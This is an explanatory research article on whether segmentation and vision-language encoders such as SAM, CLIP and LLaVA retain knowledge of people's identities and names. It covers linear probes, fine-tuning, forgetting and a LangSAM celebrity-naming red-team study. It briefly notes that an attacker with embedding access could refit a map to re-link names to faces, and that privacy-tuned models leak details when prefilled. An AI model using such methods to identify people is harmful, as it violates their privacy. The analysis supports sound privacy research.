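| CASIA-WebFace | 0.04% | 39.8% | 7.9% | 99.2% | 57.4% |
| LFW, with map fitted on CFP | 0.03% | 4.1% | 8.5% | 94.5% | 90.7% |

The CFP test had 1,500 photographs, ten of each person, so chance accuracy was 0.67%. SAM's accuracy was at that level before mapping and almost two thirds after it.

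When Rubab and colleagues allowed only rotations and reflections, which preserve all angles, SAM's rank-1 accuracy on CFP was 11.5%, compared with 63.6% for the unrestricted map. For BLIP-2 and LLaVA, rotation worked as well as the unrestricted map, so those two models arrange faces in nearly the same way. SAM's embeddings need stretching in some directions and shrinking in others, as in the example of Anna and Ben. A version of the fit that penalised large numbers in W reached only 17.7%, probably because stretching a direction in which embeddings vary little requires large numbers. In their later naming study, Rubab and colleagues explain a drop in accuracy similarly, suggesting that fine details of identity lie in such directions.

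The rank-1 figures probably overstate how well SAM separates people. As the paper defines the test, the gallery contains InternVL3's embedding of every test photograph, including the one used for the search, so finding that same photograph would count as finding the right person. Most people in LFW have only one photograph, so accuracies near 99% would be impossible if the researchers had kept these people in the test but excluded the matching photograph. With the matching photograph included, a map could score well by transferring the pose, background or lighting of a particular picture.

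The true match rates are better evidence because they measure whether two photographs show the same person. SAM's rates are poor, at 8% to 13%, but well above the 1% expected by chance. SAM also does better than chance when a random same-person pair is compared with a random different-person pair. The same-person pair has the higher similarity 83% of the time in CFP and 72% of the time in CASIA-WebFace, compared with 50% for guessing.

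Applying the map learned on CFP to LFW reduced rank-1 accuracy from 46.2% to 4.1%. The true match rate fell only from 9.7% to 8.5%, so the weak ability to match people transferred almost completely. Part of the drop in rank-1 accuracy comes from the gallery, which grew from 30% of the people in LFW to all of them. The map may also have learned to match details of CFP's fairly uniform portraits that do not help with news pictures.

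InternVL3 also limits these results. When Sony and colleagues tested the same small version on LFW, its own true match rate was only 37.2%. A map to a model that separates faces better might recover more from SAM, so 13% is not an upper limit.

### How much of the score comes from the face

Two photographs of the same person often share more than the face. If a news agency publishes several pictures from one press conference, an encoder could match them by the suit and the curtains.

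In *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of these surroundings by cropping the LFW photographs to three sizes. At a false match rate of 0.01%, OpenCLIP-H-14's true match rate was 65.0% with a tight crop, 76.8% with a medium one and 81.7% with the whole picture, which included the hair, ears, shoulders and background. The true match rate of the face recognition model ArcFace fell from 98.9% with the tight crop to 32.9% with the whole picture. OpenCLIP benefits from the surroundings, but its score with the tight crop shows that it does not depend on them entirely.

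*From Measurement to Mitigation* (George, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) compares the influence of face and background more directly. The researchers, who work at the identity verification company Persona, compared each photograph with a different picture of the same person and with a picture that had the same background but someone else's face. They revealed the photograph's background step by step. For CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and the copy-detection model SSCD, the picture with the wrong face became the closer match almost as soon as some background appeared. Face recognition models still matched the photograph to the right person until nearly all of the background was visible.

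George and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the embeddings of 320 people and tested them on 80 others. They aimed for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, much stricter than the 1% used in the tests of SAM. On photographs from CelebA, the true match rate was 5% to 7% for DINOv2 and DINOv3, 16% to 20% for CLIP and about 94% for ArcFace. These figures are rough because the test had only about 6,400 different-person pairs, too few to measure an error rate as low as 1 in 10,000. Still, CLIP also ranked above the DINO models on LFW.

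Neither of these studies reports such a test for SAM, but SAM's scores are low enough that hair, clothes and background could explain most of them. Averaging over the whole grid gives the surroundings a large influence, and the near-chance results on CPLFW fit this explanation. A useful control would run the same tests on something very simple, such as each photograph's average colours. If those colours also matched 5% of same-person pairs in LFW, SAM's score there would be almost no evidence that it can tell faces apart.

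### What a linear probe can and cannot show

If a linear probe or a fitted map works on people who were not in the fitting data, the embeddings contain information that helps to separate people, and a simple calculation can extract it. The map cannot have created this information because, as Rubab and colleagues point out, a fixed linear function of an embedding adds nothing about the person in the photograph.

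The embeddings may contain information about identity that the model doesn't use. The original photograph contains information about who is in it, and the encoder may not have discarded all of it. SAM's mask decoder has its own parameters, which Meta trained for drawing masks, and it may not use the directions that W enlarges. In the example of Anna and Ben, a decoder could multiply the second number by zero. The masks would then be the same whoever was in the picture, even though the researcher's map would still separate the two people perfectly.

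A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is missing, because the result depends on the kind of probe. Sony and colleagues trained several simple classifiers to predict gender from SAM's averaged embeddings. For one SAM encoder, two linear methods reached 71% and 86% on the same data. The better one, linear discriminant analysis, adjusts for how much the embeddings vary in each direction, which helps when the useful directions account for little of the variation. A probe of the full grid might find still more, because averaging discards positions.

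To find out whether SAM uses identity information, researchers would have to intervene in the model. They could remove from the embeddings the directions that distinguish one person from another, run the mask decoder on what remains and compare the masks. A change in the masks might not mean that SAM uses identity, because the same directions may also help the decoder find the edge of someone's hair. The comparison would therefore need a control, such as removing equally large components that carry no identity information.

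## Why the knowledge survives fine-tuning

A developer who builds a road-scene segmenter may start with an encoder that links some people's appearance to their names, then fine-tune it on thousands of labelled street photographs. These links can survive even though the fine-tuning does not reward the model for naming anyone. Any frozen part of the model keeps the same parameters, so the links stored there remain. In the parts that do change, training tends to have little effect on what the model learned about things absent from the new data.

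### What gradient steps leave unchanged

Suppose a very small model gives each region of a picture a score, which should be 1 if the region shows a person:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The feature x₁ is 1 if the region has the shape of a person. The feature x₂ is 1 if the person is Maria Lund, the invented film star from the premiere example, and 0 otherwise. After pre-training, the weights are w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, so the model reacts strongly to Lund. The developer then fine-tunes the model on street photographs that don't include her.

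Every person in these photographs has the features (1, 0) and the correct score y = 1. Training reduces the squared error (s − y)², and the gradient for each weight is 2(s − y) times that weight's feature. The first score is 0.5, so the gradient is 2 × (−0.5) × 1 = −1 for w₁ and 2 × (−0.5) × 0 = 0 for w₂. With a learning rate of 0.1, which sets the size of each step, w₁ rises to 0.6 and w₂ stays at 2. Further steps bring w₁ close to 1 but never change w₂. If Lund later walks past the camera, her score is about 3, while everyone else's is about 1.

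Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues proved a general version of this for a linear encoder followed by a linear output layer in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). During fine-tuning, the encoder's gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so the encoder's response doesn't change in any direction at right angles to all of them.

Weight decay, a common addition to training, does affect unused weights. In its usual form, it multiplies every weight by (1 − learning rate × decay) at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0001, a decay of 0.1 and 10,000 steps, the share of w₂ that remains is

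(1 − 0.0001 × 0.1)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

Lund's weight falls from 2 to about 1.8, and she still stands out. Halving the weight would take about 69,000 steps. Some developers use no weight decay. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) lists a decay of 0 and a learning rate of 0.00002 for LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. LLaVA-1.5's main fine-tuning stage took about 5,200 steps, so even a decay of 0.1 would have shrunk the weights by only about 1%.

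### When the fine-tuning data do show the person

Real street photographs contain many people, some of whom the encoder may be able to recognise. If Lund does appear in some of the training pictures, the correct score for her is 1, as for everyone else, so training pushes the model to ignore her identity. In the one-layer model, w₂ would shrink to zero.

With an encoder and an output layer, the result depends on where training starts. Let b be the encoder's weight for Lund's identity and v the output layer's weight for the same feature. The feature then changes the score by v × b. Training has to bring this product to zero, which it can do by reducing either weight to zero. The gradient for b is proportional to v, and the gradient for v is proportional to b, so with very small steps the difference b² − v² stays constant during training.

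If b starts at 1 and v at 0.5, the difference is 0.75. Training ends with v = 0 and b = √0.75, or about 0.87. The output layer no longer responds to Lund, but the encoder still represents her. If v starts at 2 instead, the difference is −3, and training can only end with b = 0, so the encoder loses the feature. The final scores are the same in both cases.

A developer who adds a new output layer usually starts it with small or zero weights, which in this simple model limits changes to the encoder. The example also suggests that removing all pictures of people from the fine-tuning data would be a poor way to make a model forget them, because without those pictures there is no gradient to remove the feature.

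### Where deep networks depart from this picture

In a deep network, one parameter affects many features and no weight is reserved for identity, so training on cars and kerbs can change how the encoder represents faces. Kumar and colleagues measured such changes in a network that they fine-tuned to recognise 17 kinds of animal. The training pictures showed some varieties of each animal, such as black bears, and the test pictures showed others, such as polar bears. The embeddings of new pictures of the trained varieties moved by an average distance of 0.0188, and those of the unseen varieties moved by 0.0167, almost 90% as far. Even a linear model would have shown some movement, because polar bears share many features with black bears, but movement this large shows that the effects of training can spread well beyond the varieties in the training pictures.

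The output layer's initial weights mattered a great deal in this experiment too. When Kumar and colleagues trained the output layer alone before training the whole network, the two distances fell to 0.0011 and 0.0009. An output layer that starts with random weights makes large errors, and correcting them changes the encoder more than the new task requires.

A slow learning rate for the encoder can have a similar effect. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied a small non-linear network that had learned all but one of the features it needed. They proved that if the output layer trains much faster than the hidden layer, the network can learn the missing feature while keeping the old ones. The proof covers an idealised limit, with random inputs and features at right angles to one another, but it shows that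 a non-linear network can learn something new without overwriting what it already represents.

### Five models and 500 celebrities

The celebrity study by Caldarella and colleagues is also the best-known test of whether names survive fine-tuning. Each of the five models it tested has a vision encoder, a language model and a connector that converts the encoder's embeddings into a form the language model can use. The researchers argued that developers had trained the connectors on data with few or no names, so any names in the answers had to come from pre-training.

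They collected 25,000 photographs, 50 of each of 500 celebrities, and removed the 1,171 in which software detected part of the celebrity's name as written text. They then used five types of request, each in six phrasings, and counted an answer as a success if it contained the right name. The table gives the average percentage of pictures that produced a success.

| Model | "Describe the picture" | "Describe the person" | "Who is the person?" | "Describe the celebrity" | "Who is the celebrity?" |
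|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 with Flan-T5 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 6.94 | 4.49 | 7.21 |
| BLIP-2 with OPT | 1.43 | 2.85 | 5.24 | 3.47 | 4.60 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 4.14 | 3.59 | 9.56 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 7.12 | 1.50 | 6.83 |
| PaliGemma | 1.12 | 2.79 | 7.81 | 6.18 | 7.66 |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. But the older models could produce names, sometimes when the user had asked only for a description.

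How often LLaVA-1.5 named people correctly depended heavily on the phrasing of the question. With the same pictures and parameters, it gave the right name for 9.2% of the pictures when asked "Can you name the person in this image?" but for only 0.6% when asked "Who is depicted in this picture?"

Fine-tuning a model to protect privacy can also change its answers more than its knowledge. *Beyond Output Suppression* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to withhold invented names, addresses and phone numbers printed in pictures. The models withheld most of these details under normal conditions, but leaked substantially more when given the first few words of the original model's answer. Inside the language model, the representation of the picture had hardly changed except in the last few layers. The experiment tested reading printed text rather than recognising people, but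 a model trained to refuse to name people could behave the same way.

### Which parts could have forgotten

In at least three of Caldarella and colleagues' five models, the vision encoder was frozen, so it could not lose what it had already learned. *BLIP-2* (2023) describes keeping both the vision encoder and the language model frozen. *OpenVision* (2025) explains that the LLaVA-1.5 recipe also freezes the encoder and updates only the language model and the component connecting the two. According to *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning* (2024), the language model is also frozen during the first of LLaVA-1.5's two training stages. Caldarella and colleagues do not say which parts of LLaVA-1.6 and PaliGemma were frozen.

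The study therefore mostly tests whether a connecting part trained without names can carry information about a person from an encoder to a language model that already contains the name. The simple gradient argument does not explain how it could. A new connecting part starts with random weights, and if the training data never involved a celebrity's identity, the weights for that identity would stay random and the information needed to name the person would not reach the language model.

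A likely explanation is that identity shares directions with other visual information. The connecting part is trained on captions about all kinds of things, including ordinary people, and learns a general conversion that also works for celebrities. The linear map that allowed CLIP's names to be used with face recognition embeddings worked in much the same way, since the researchers fitted it without names and tested it on new people. Caldarella and colleagues leave the question open.

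Their statement that LLaVA's training data contained no names also needs checking. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists the training data for LLaVA-1.5, which includes OCR-VQA and TextCaps, used to teach the model to read text in pictures, and ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Such text can easily include names, though a name would help the model recognise someone only if it came with a picture of that person. For the BLIP-2 models, Caldarella and colleagues did count the names, and found that about 2,000 of more than 114 million captions named one of 142 celebrities on their list. The BLIP-2 models did not name people more often than the others overall, but the models differ in too many other ways for this to show that the captions had no effect.

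### Do the low rates need a guessing baseline?

A model that always gave the same celebrity's name would be right for one celebrity in 500, or 0.2% of the pictures. LLaVA-1.5's score of 9.56% is almost 50 times higher, but this comparison overstates how well it recognises individuals. A model could get about the same score by sorting people into 48 groups by age, sex, hair and skin colour, and giving one fixed name for each group. It would then name 48 of the celebrities correctly every time and the others never.

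For example, a model might call every blond actor of about 50 by the name of the most famous one. The study would count this as correct whenever the picture showed that actor, and it does not report how often the models gave a wrong name. Such guesses would also favour names that are common in the training data, so the higher naming rates for names common in LAION-5B do not rule out guessing.

Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole result. The models did not have the list of 500 names, so if they were guessing, they would often have named celebrities outside the test. OpenAI had also found in a test that CLIP, which supplies LLaVA-1.5's encoder, can distinguish many celebrities when it has a list of names. But without a count of wrong names, nobody can tell how much of the 9.56% comes from recognition. A useful control would be to show the models unknown people who resemble the celebrities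 and count how often the models give the celebrities' names.

### Changed backgrounds and pixelated faces

Caldarella and colleagues placed the celebrities in front of a plain white background as well as landscapes. In another test, they used a detector to find the faces and pixelated them with a 10 by 10 grid. They also combined the two changes.

The paper compares LLaVA-1.5's rate of 8.77% with pixelated faces, measured with a single phrasing of the question, to its original rate of 9.56%, an average over six phrasings. The table uses the same phrasing, "Who is the celebrity in the picture?", for every version of the pictures.

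| Model | Original | Landscape | White background | Pixelated face | Pixelated face and landscape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 with Flan-T5 | 7.20 | 4.94 | 5.74 | 6.36 | 4.39 |
| BLIP-2 with OPT | 6.80 | 3.93 | 4.46 | 6.36 | 3.66 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10.08 | 8.77 | 9.11 | 8.77 | 7.55 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7.97 | 5.18 | 6.41 | 4.93 | 3.23 |
| PaliGemma | 7.84 | 6.51 | 6.84 | 5.89 | 5.01 |

The effects are more consistent when the phrasing is kept the same. The paper reports that pixelating faces raised the success rate of BLIP-2 with OPT from 4.60% to 6.36%, but with the same phrasing, the rate fell slightly, from 6.80% to 6.36%. When the researchers changed both the face and the background, LLaVA-1.5 kept three quarters of its successes, while LLaVA-1.6 kept only about 40%.

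Caldarella and colleagues conclude that blurring may not be enough to protect people's identities, which is a reasonable warning for anyone who plans to pixelate faces before giving pictures to such a model. But if a model names people almost as often without a clear face, it may not have relied mainly on the face. A pixelated picture still shows the person's hair, build, clothing and general skin tone. The face detector may also have missed some faces.

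The encoders may also have memorised some of the test photographs during pre-training, since the researchers used publicly available pictures of celebrities. A model could then recognise a famous dress or pose from a particular photograph, whether or not the face is visible. Testing only photographs taken after the models' training would help to rule this out, and covering the entire head would show how much the models rely on clothing and build. Until someone runs such controls, the study is better evidence that knowledge of names survives fine-tuning than that knowledge of faces does.

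### When fine-tuning destroys knowledge

Many experiments have found large losses of ability after fine-tuning, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (Metz, Hill and O'Toole, 2025) reviews evidence that direct fine-tuning can substantially reduce what CLIP and DINOv2 can do. But the study it cites for DINOv2 (Akbarian Bafghi, Harilal and colleagues, 2024) used the original DINO, an earlier encoder that also learned without labels.

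Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues fine-tuned DINO on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of 100 kinds of object. They then measured how well the encoder could still classify pictures from ImageNet, the much larger collection it was pre-trained on, by comparing each picture with its nearest neighbours.

| Parts trained | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy on ImageNet afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| New output layer only, encoder frozen | 80.6% | 76.1% |
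| Top three layers | 84.6% | 74.2% |
| Small added matrices (LoRA) | 88.3% | 66.0% |
| All layers | 88.1% | 25.2% |

Training all the layers destroyed most of the old ability, while training only the top three reduced it by about two points. The researchers used learning rates of 0.005 to 0.05, at least 250 times LLaVA-1.5's rate. Rates are not strictly comparable between training methods, but a difference this large may explain much of the loss. In a related experiment, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues found that a high learning rate reduced ImageNet accuracy by 10% but hardly affected performance on the new task.

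LoRA leaves the original weights W frozen and adds the product of two small trainable matrices, so the new weights are W + AB. A model can still forget while the added matrices are active. *Least but not Last* (2026) reports that LoRA lowered DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet by about 5 to 29 points, depending on the new dataset. But anyone who has the added matrices as a separate file can leave them out and recover the original model with all its knowledge.

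### Lost knowledge or a lost connection

How much a model seems to forget also depends on the test. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* that fine-tuning only CLIP's image encoder can misalign it with the text encoder. A test that compares images with written names may then fail even though the image embeddings still separate the categories. They therefore fitted a new linear probe to the embeddings before and after fine-tuning and measured the change in accuracy.

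The losses were much smaller by this measure. After standard fine-tuning of CLIP on ten different tasks, average accuracy on other tasks fell by between 1 and 11 points. The loss was largest after training on photographs of house numbers and smallest after training on a varied set of everyday objects. When the researchers fine-tuned several encoders on ImageNet, the larger version of each lost less accuracy than the smaller one. Masked autoencoders, the type of encoder from which Meta built SAM, lost 4 to 5 points, compared with 2 to 3 for DINOv2.

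In a segmentation system, such a change could break the link between a typed name and a face without removing the information that distinguishes faces. A user who typed the name would get nothing useful, but an attacker with access to the embeddings might restore the link by fitting a new map.

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning damages fine distinctions more than coarse ones. *CLIP-FMoE* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP on detailed captions reduced its average accuracy on standard classification tests by nearly 4%, with especially clear losses on fine-grained categories such as aircraft models. Telling two people apart is also a fine distinction, so a model might lose the ability to recognise individuals faster than the ability to recognise dogs or buses. But these tests relied on written category names, so part of the loss may come from the broken connection that Mukhoti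 and colleagues describe.

Developers often try to prevent forgetting because they want to keep a model's general abilities. Mukhoti and colleagues did so by penalising changes to the encoder's internal features during fine-tuning. In the experiment with house numbers, this reduced the average loss from 11 points to 0.3. The penalty applies to all features alike, so it would probably preserve knowledge of individuals as well.

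### What is known about identity and segmentation

Metz and colleagues come closest to measuring how well encoders recognise individuals before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned three encoders on faces, whole bodies and objects at the same time, using labels that identified which pictures showed the same person. On pairs of photographs from LFW, where guessing is right half the time, DINOv3's accuracy rose from 85.4% to as much as 97.0%, and CLIP's rose from 96.9% to as much as 99.1%. Improvement was expected, because the encoders had been trained to recognise people. The researchers also fine-tuned encoders on bodies alone, but the substantial losses they found were in recognising objects.

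No published experiment appears to measure how well an encoder tells people apart, or names them, before and after fine-tuning for segmentation. The results for objects are only a rough guide. Segmentation needs precise outlines, so training for it may preserve details of hair and clothing that a classifier would discard. But it also treats all people as one category, which could remove differences between them if the training is long enough. SAM would be a convenient first case, because researchers could run the same face tests on its encoder and on a masked autoencoder that hasn't been trained on segmentation masks.

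For now, the best guide to how much knowledge survives is how much the developer changed the encoder. A frozen encoder keeps all of it. A short fine-tuning run with a low learning rate and varied pictures probably leaves most of it, although typed names may work less well. Heavy losses are most likely when a developer trains every layer at a high learning rate on a narrow set of pictures. MultiMatte, a background remover that changes 2.27% of SAM 3's parameters, is much closer to the frozen case than to this one, so its developers should assume that it retains most of whatever SAM 3 holds about particular people.

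## Asking a segmentation model for a named person

If a segmentation model has learned people's names, this matters to an ordinary user only if typing a name changes the output. Jankowski and colleagues tested this in a 2024 red-teaming study, a deliberate search for a model's failures, presented at a workshop of the computer vision conference CVPR. They typed celebrities' full names into LangSAM, a system built around SAM, and counted how often it marked the right face. For several names it did clearly better than guessing. But distinguishing men's names from women's would be enough to produce many of the scores, and SAM is not the part of the system that responds to names.

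### From a name to a mask

LangSAM is an open-source program for text-prompted segmentation, in which the user describes in words what the system should mark. It combines SAM with Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around the objects the user describes (Medeiros, *Language Segment-Anything*).

Grounding DINO receives the image and the text and returns boxes. SAM then receives the image and the boxes and returns a mask for each box. In the source code of samgeo's *text_sam* module, a version of LangSAM adapted for satellite images, the function that runs Grounding DINO takes the user's text, while the function that runs SAM takes only the image and the boxes. If Grounding DINO finds nothing, the program does not run SAM.

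Suppose a user gives Grounding DINO a group photograph and the prompt "Maria Lund", and it draws a box around the woman on the left. SAM then outlines her. If Grounding DINO had drawn the same box for "Nina Falk" or "woman in a hat", SAM would have produced the same mask.

*Grounding DINO* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) used a Swin Transformer to encode images and BERT-base to encode text. BERT is a language model that Google trained only on text. Many similar detectors rely on CLIP, but Grounding DINO does not, so it could not directly inherit CLIP's links between faces and names.

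After encoding the image and the text, the detector passes information between them in both directions through six layers. It then selects the 900 image locations that best match any part of the text, usually out of more than 10,000, and turns each of them into a box. Each box gets a score for every word:

p_ij = 1 / (1 + exp(−q_i · t_j))

Here q_i is the embedding of box i and t_j is the embedding of word j. The text encoder splits rare words into pieces, and each piece gets its own score. The program keeps every box whose highest score is above a threshold, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.35 in an example.

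Only the highest score counts, so one word of a name can be enough for the program to keep a box. For example, it keeps the box around a face that scores 0.38 for "prince" and 0.20 for "william". But the embedding of "prince" also depends on the word "william", so the detector doesn't necessarily treat every prince the same way.

Grounding DINO also compares each box's score with the threshold separately, so a name can produce no boxes or a box around everyone in the picture. In OpenAI's celebrity test, by contrast, CLIP assigned exactly one name to each photograph.

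### Where the detector could have learned names

The samgeo code loads the larger of Grounding DINO's two public versions, and the original LangSAM probably did the same. Liu and colleagues trained this version on three kinds of data.

Detection datasets, such as Objects365 and COCO, contain images in which people have drawn boxes around objects from a fixed list of categories, and the training program turns the category names into text. Grounding datasets, such as Flickr30k Entities and RefCOCO, link boxes to longer descriptions of their contents. The detector learns phrases such as "person" or "man in blue" from both, but the annotators had little reason to name the strangers in the pictures.

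Names are more likely to come from Cap4M, a set of about four million captioned web images. An earlier detector called GLIP drew the boxes automatically by matching phrases from the captions to parts of the images. *Grounded Language-Image Pre-training* (2021) describes the same method applied to 24 million web images, which produced 78.1 million boxes with a confidence above 0.5 and 58.4 million different noun phrases. A person's name is also a noun phrase, so unless someone removed the names from the captions, "Maria Lund at the premiere" could become a box labeled "Maria Lund".

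If Lund is alone in the photograph, GLIP can attach her name to the right box without knowing what she looks like. A detector trained on many such boxes will learn that personal names refer to people, because every captioned name is an example of this. It will learn what a particular person looks like only if that person appears often enough. Cap4M is about a hundredth the size of CLIP's training set, so a celebrity with 500 named photographs in CLIP's data might have only five in Cap4M.

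BERT could have learned from text alone that Angelina Jolie is an actress and Abdullah Gul is a Turkish politician. If the detector has also learned what actresses and politicians tend to look like, it can make a reasonable guess about both people without having seen either.

### Nine faces and one name

Jankowski and colleagues chose 16 celebrities, eight women and eight men, from the CelebA dataset. For each test, they picked photographs of nine different celebrities at random and arranged them in a three-by-three grid. They typed in a celebrity's full name and recorded which faces LangSAM marked. A face counted as marked only if it had both a box and a mask.

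Each grid shows several faces, so the system cannot succeed by marking the only person in the picture. To check whether a face's position mattered, the researchers rearranged the faces in each grid five times. They measured precision, recall and F1 for each name.

The named person seems to have been in every grid. When asked for Orlando Bloom, LangSAM marked every face and had a precision of 11.1%, or one correct face in nine. The experiment therefore does not show what LangSAM does when the named person is absent, as in most street footage.

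### What guessing would score

The paper compares LangSAM with a random classifier but doesn't give the random classifier's scores. The baselines below and the number of faces marked per grid are not in the paper, but they can be calculated from its design and scores.

Let R be the recall and k the average number of faces that the system marks in a grid. Since each grid contains one correct face,

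precision = R / k

F1 = 2R / (k + 1)

A system that chooses faces at random has a precision of 1/9, or 11.1%, however many it chooses. If it marks one face per grid, its F1 is also 11.1%. If it marks all nine, its recall is 1 and its F1 rises to 2/10, or 20%. This is the highest expected F1 for a system with no knowledge of whose faces they are.

Now suppose a system infers the named person's sex from the name and marks every face of that sex. The other eight faces in the grid come from the 15 remaining celebrities, seven of whom have the same sex as the named person. On average, 8 × 7/15 = 3.73 of those seven will be in the grid. Including the named person, the system marks an average of 4.73 faces, so its precision is 1/4.73, or 21.1%, and its F1 is 2/5.73, or 34.9%.

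The first formula also gives the number of faces that LangSAM marked, because k is recall divided by precision. The table lists the names in order of precision, with the two baselines in italics.

| Name typed | Precision | Recall | F1 | Faces marked per grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Burrell | 34.3% | 80.6% | 48.1% | 2.3 |
| Prince William | 32.5% | 68.0% | 43.9% | 2.1 |
| Nicolas Cage | 31.5% | 52.1% | 39.2% | 1.7 |
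| Abdullah Gul | 25.7% | 50.0% | 33.9% | 1.9 |
| Keira Knightley | 25.0% | 43.0% | 31.6% | 1.7 |
| Jennifer Lopez | 24.9% | 53.6% | 34.0% | 2.2 |
| Britney Spears | 23.2% | 96.6% | 37.4% | 4.2 |
| Angelina Jolie | 22.9% | 73.4% | 34.9% | 3.2 |
| *Everyone of the right sex* | 21.1% | 100% | 34.9% | 4.7 |
| Salma Hayek | 17.3% | 87.4% | 28.8% | 5.1 |
| Jennifer Aniston | 15.6% | 40.7% | 22.6% | 2.6 |
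| Nicole Kidman | 12.7% | 66.0% | 21.3% | 5.2 |
| Mick Jagger | 11.9% | 73.1% | 20.4% | 6.1 |
| Madonna | 11.2% | 99.7% | 20.1% | 8.9 |
| Orlando Bloom | 11.1% | 100% | 20.0% | 9.0 |
| Michael Jackson | 11.1% | 100% | 20.0% | 9.0 |
| *Every face* | 11.1% | 100% | 20.0% | 9.0 |
| Keanu Reeves | 4.0% | 8.7% | 5.5% | 2.2 |

LangSAM averaged 19.7% precision and 28.9% F1 over the 16 names. A system that used only the sex of each person would have done better on both measures.

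### The names that beat the baselines

Britney Spears has one of the highest F1 scores, but selecting faces by sex alone would give a similar result. When given her name, LangSAM marked 4.2 faces per grid, slightly fewer than the expected number of women. It may simply have marked nearly all the women and few or none of the men.

F1 makes some of the more selective results look worse than they are. Keira Knightley's score of 31.6% is below the 34.9% for marking everyone of the right sex, but LangSAM marked only 1.7 faces per grid for her. Choosing that many women at random would give a recall of 36% and an F1 of 27%. Precision is easier to compare because choosing at random among people of the right sex gives an expected precision of 21.1%, however many faces are chosen. Half of the names have a precision above this baseline, though most of those are only a few points above it.

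Paul Burrell, Prince William and Nicolas Cage are clearly above it. LangSAM marked Burrell's own face in 81% of the grids, and each of the other faces in an average of 19%. For Prince William, the figures were 68% and 18%. Jankowski and colleagues find these two results intriguing because both men are connected to the British royal family, which Burrell served as a butler.

These scores are still far too low for finding someone in a crowd. If Burrell were among 1,000 people with a similar mix of appearances, LangSAM would also mark about 190 of the others. But the results show that some names give the system information about a person's appearance besides their sex.

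Even for the names where the program marked almost everybody, the model may have given the right person a higher score. Suppose that Madonna's face scored 0.60 for her name and the other eight faces scored 0.40. With a threshold of 0.35, the program would mark all nine faces, and its precision would be 11.1%. With a threshold of 0.50, it would mark only Madonna's.

When Liu and colleagues tested descriptions that refer to a single object, they used only the highest-scoring box. Applying the same rule here would show how often Madonna's own face ranked first. Without it, her result is evidence only that LangSAM failed to single her out at the threshold used. The detector may still associate her name with her face. Marking too many things is also a general weakness of the detector. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes produces false positives and tends to draw several boxes when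 a description fits only one object.

### Why Keanu Reeves scored below chance

When prompted with Keanu Reeves's name, LangSAM marked an average of 2.2 faces per grid, about as many as for Prince William. Marking that many faces at random would have included Reeves in 24% of the grids, but LangSAM marked him in only 8.7%. Each of the other faces was about three times as likely as his to be marked.

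A lack of knowledge would not produce such a low score. The name seems to have led the detector to people who did not look like Reeves in these photographs. Perhaps it associated his unusual first name with a different appearance, but the scores do not show which faces it matched to the name.

If a name can steer the detector towards the wrong people, it can also steer it towards the right person by luck. If a detector arbitrarily linked each name to two of the eight people of the right sex, the named person would be one of the two a quarter of the time, so about four of the 16 names would appear to work.

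This cannot be the whole explanation, because the other 12 names would then have a recall of zero, and only Reeves's is close to that. Accidental preferences could still have raised some scores and lowered others. Counting how often the model marked each of the 16 people for each name would help to separate these preferences from recognition.

### Age, style and the choice of photographs

A detector that used little more than a person's sex could beat every score in the table. Suppose four of the eight men usually wear suits, and the detector marks men in suits when given any of those four names. It would mark the named man and, on average, 8 × 3/15 = 1.6 others, for a precision of 1/2.6, or 38.5%, and an F1 of 2/3.6, or 55.6%. Burrell, the highest-scoring person, reached only 34.3% and 48.1%.

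Age, hair or skin tone could help in the same way. The eight men include a prince, a former president, rock musicians and film actors, who may dress and wear their hair quite differently. The word "prince" alone might suggest formal clothes. The name "Paul Burrell" is less revealing, so the detector would need information about the man himself. But that information could have come from text about a royal butler in BERT's training data, without any link to his face. Face recognition may have contributed to these results, but all of them could be explained without it.

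The paper's error bars do not settle the question. Spears's precision is 23.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, about four standard deviations above the 21.1% for sex alone. But Jankowski and colleagues calculated this deviation from five arrangements of the same faces. Its small size shows only that the position of a face hardly mattered, so the detector did not, for example, strongly favour the middle of the grid.

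With only eight people of each sex, the scores depend heavily on who was chosen. Other photographs of Spears, or a different group of celebrities, could have changed her score by much more than half a point. If the researchers had chosen more men who resembled Prince William, the same model would probably have had lower precision for him.

### Which part of the system knows the names

Jankowski and colleagues present the result as a finding about SAM, citing "its capability to outperform a random classifier in facial classification tasks", but SAM never receives the name. It could change a score only by failing to produce a mask for one of the detector's boxes. SAM's embeddings contain a little information that distinguishes people, but LangSAM gives SAM no name to compare it with.

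The paper makes this harder to see by describing Grounding DINO as a text encoder or "prompt encoder" for SAM. Grounding DINO is a complete detector, and SAM receives its boxes rather than its text embeddings. The paper explains this correctly in a separate experiment, where the researchers made tiny changes to images to spoil SAM's masks. They kept the detector's box fixed so that they attacked only SAM. If they had kept the boxes fixed in the celebrity experiment, every name would have produced the same masks.

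Jankowski and colleagues acknowledge that the biases they found "could largely originate from the GroundingDINO prompt encoder", but say they were testing LangSAM as a complete system. They add that developers can easily replace the part that handles text, so it is important to analyse how that part performs before deployment. On their code page, they describe the experiment more precisely, as a check on whether LangSAM can unintentionally classify celebrities.

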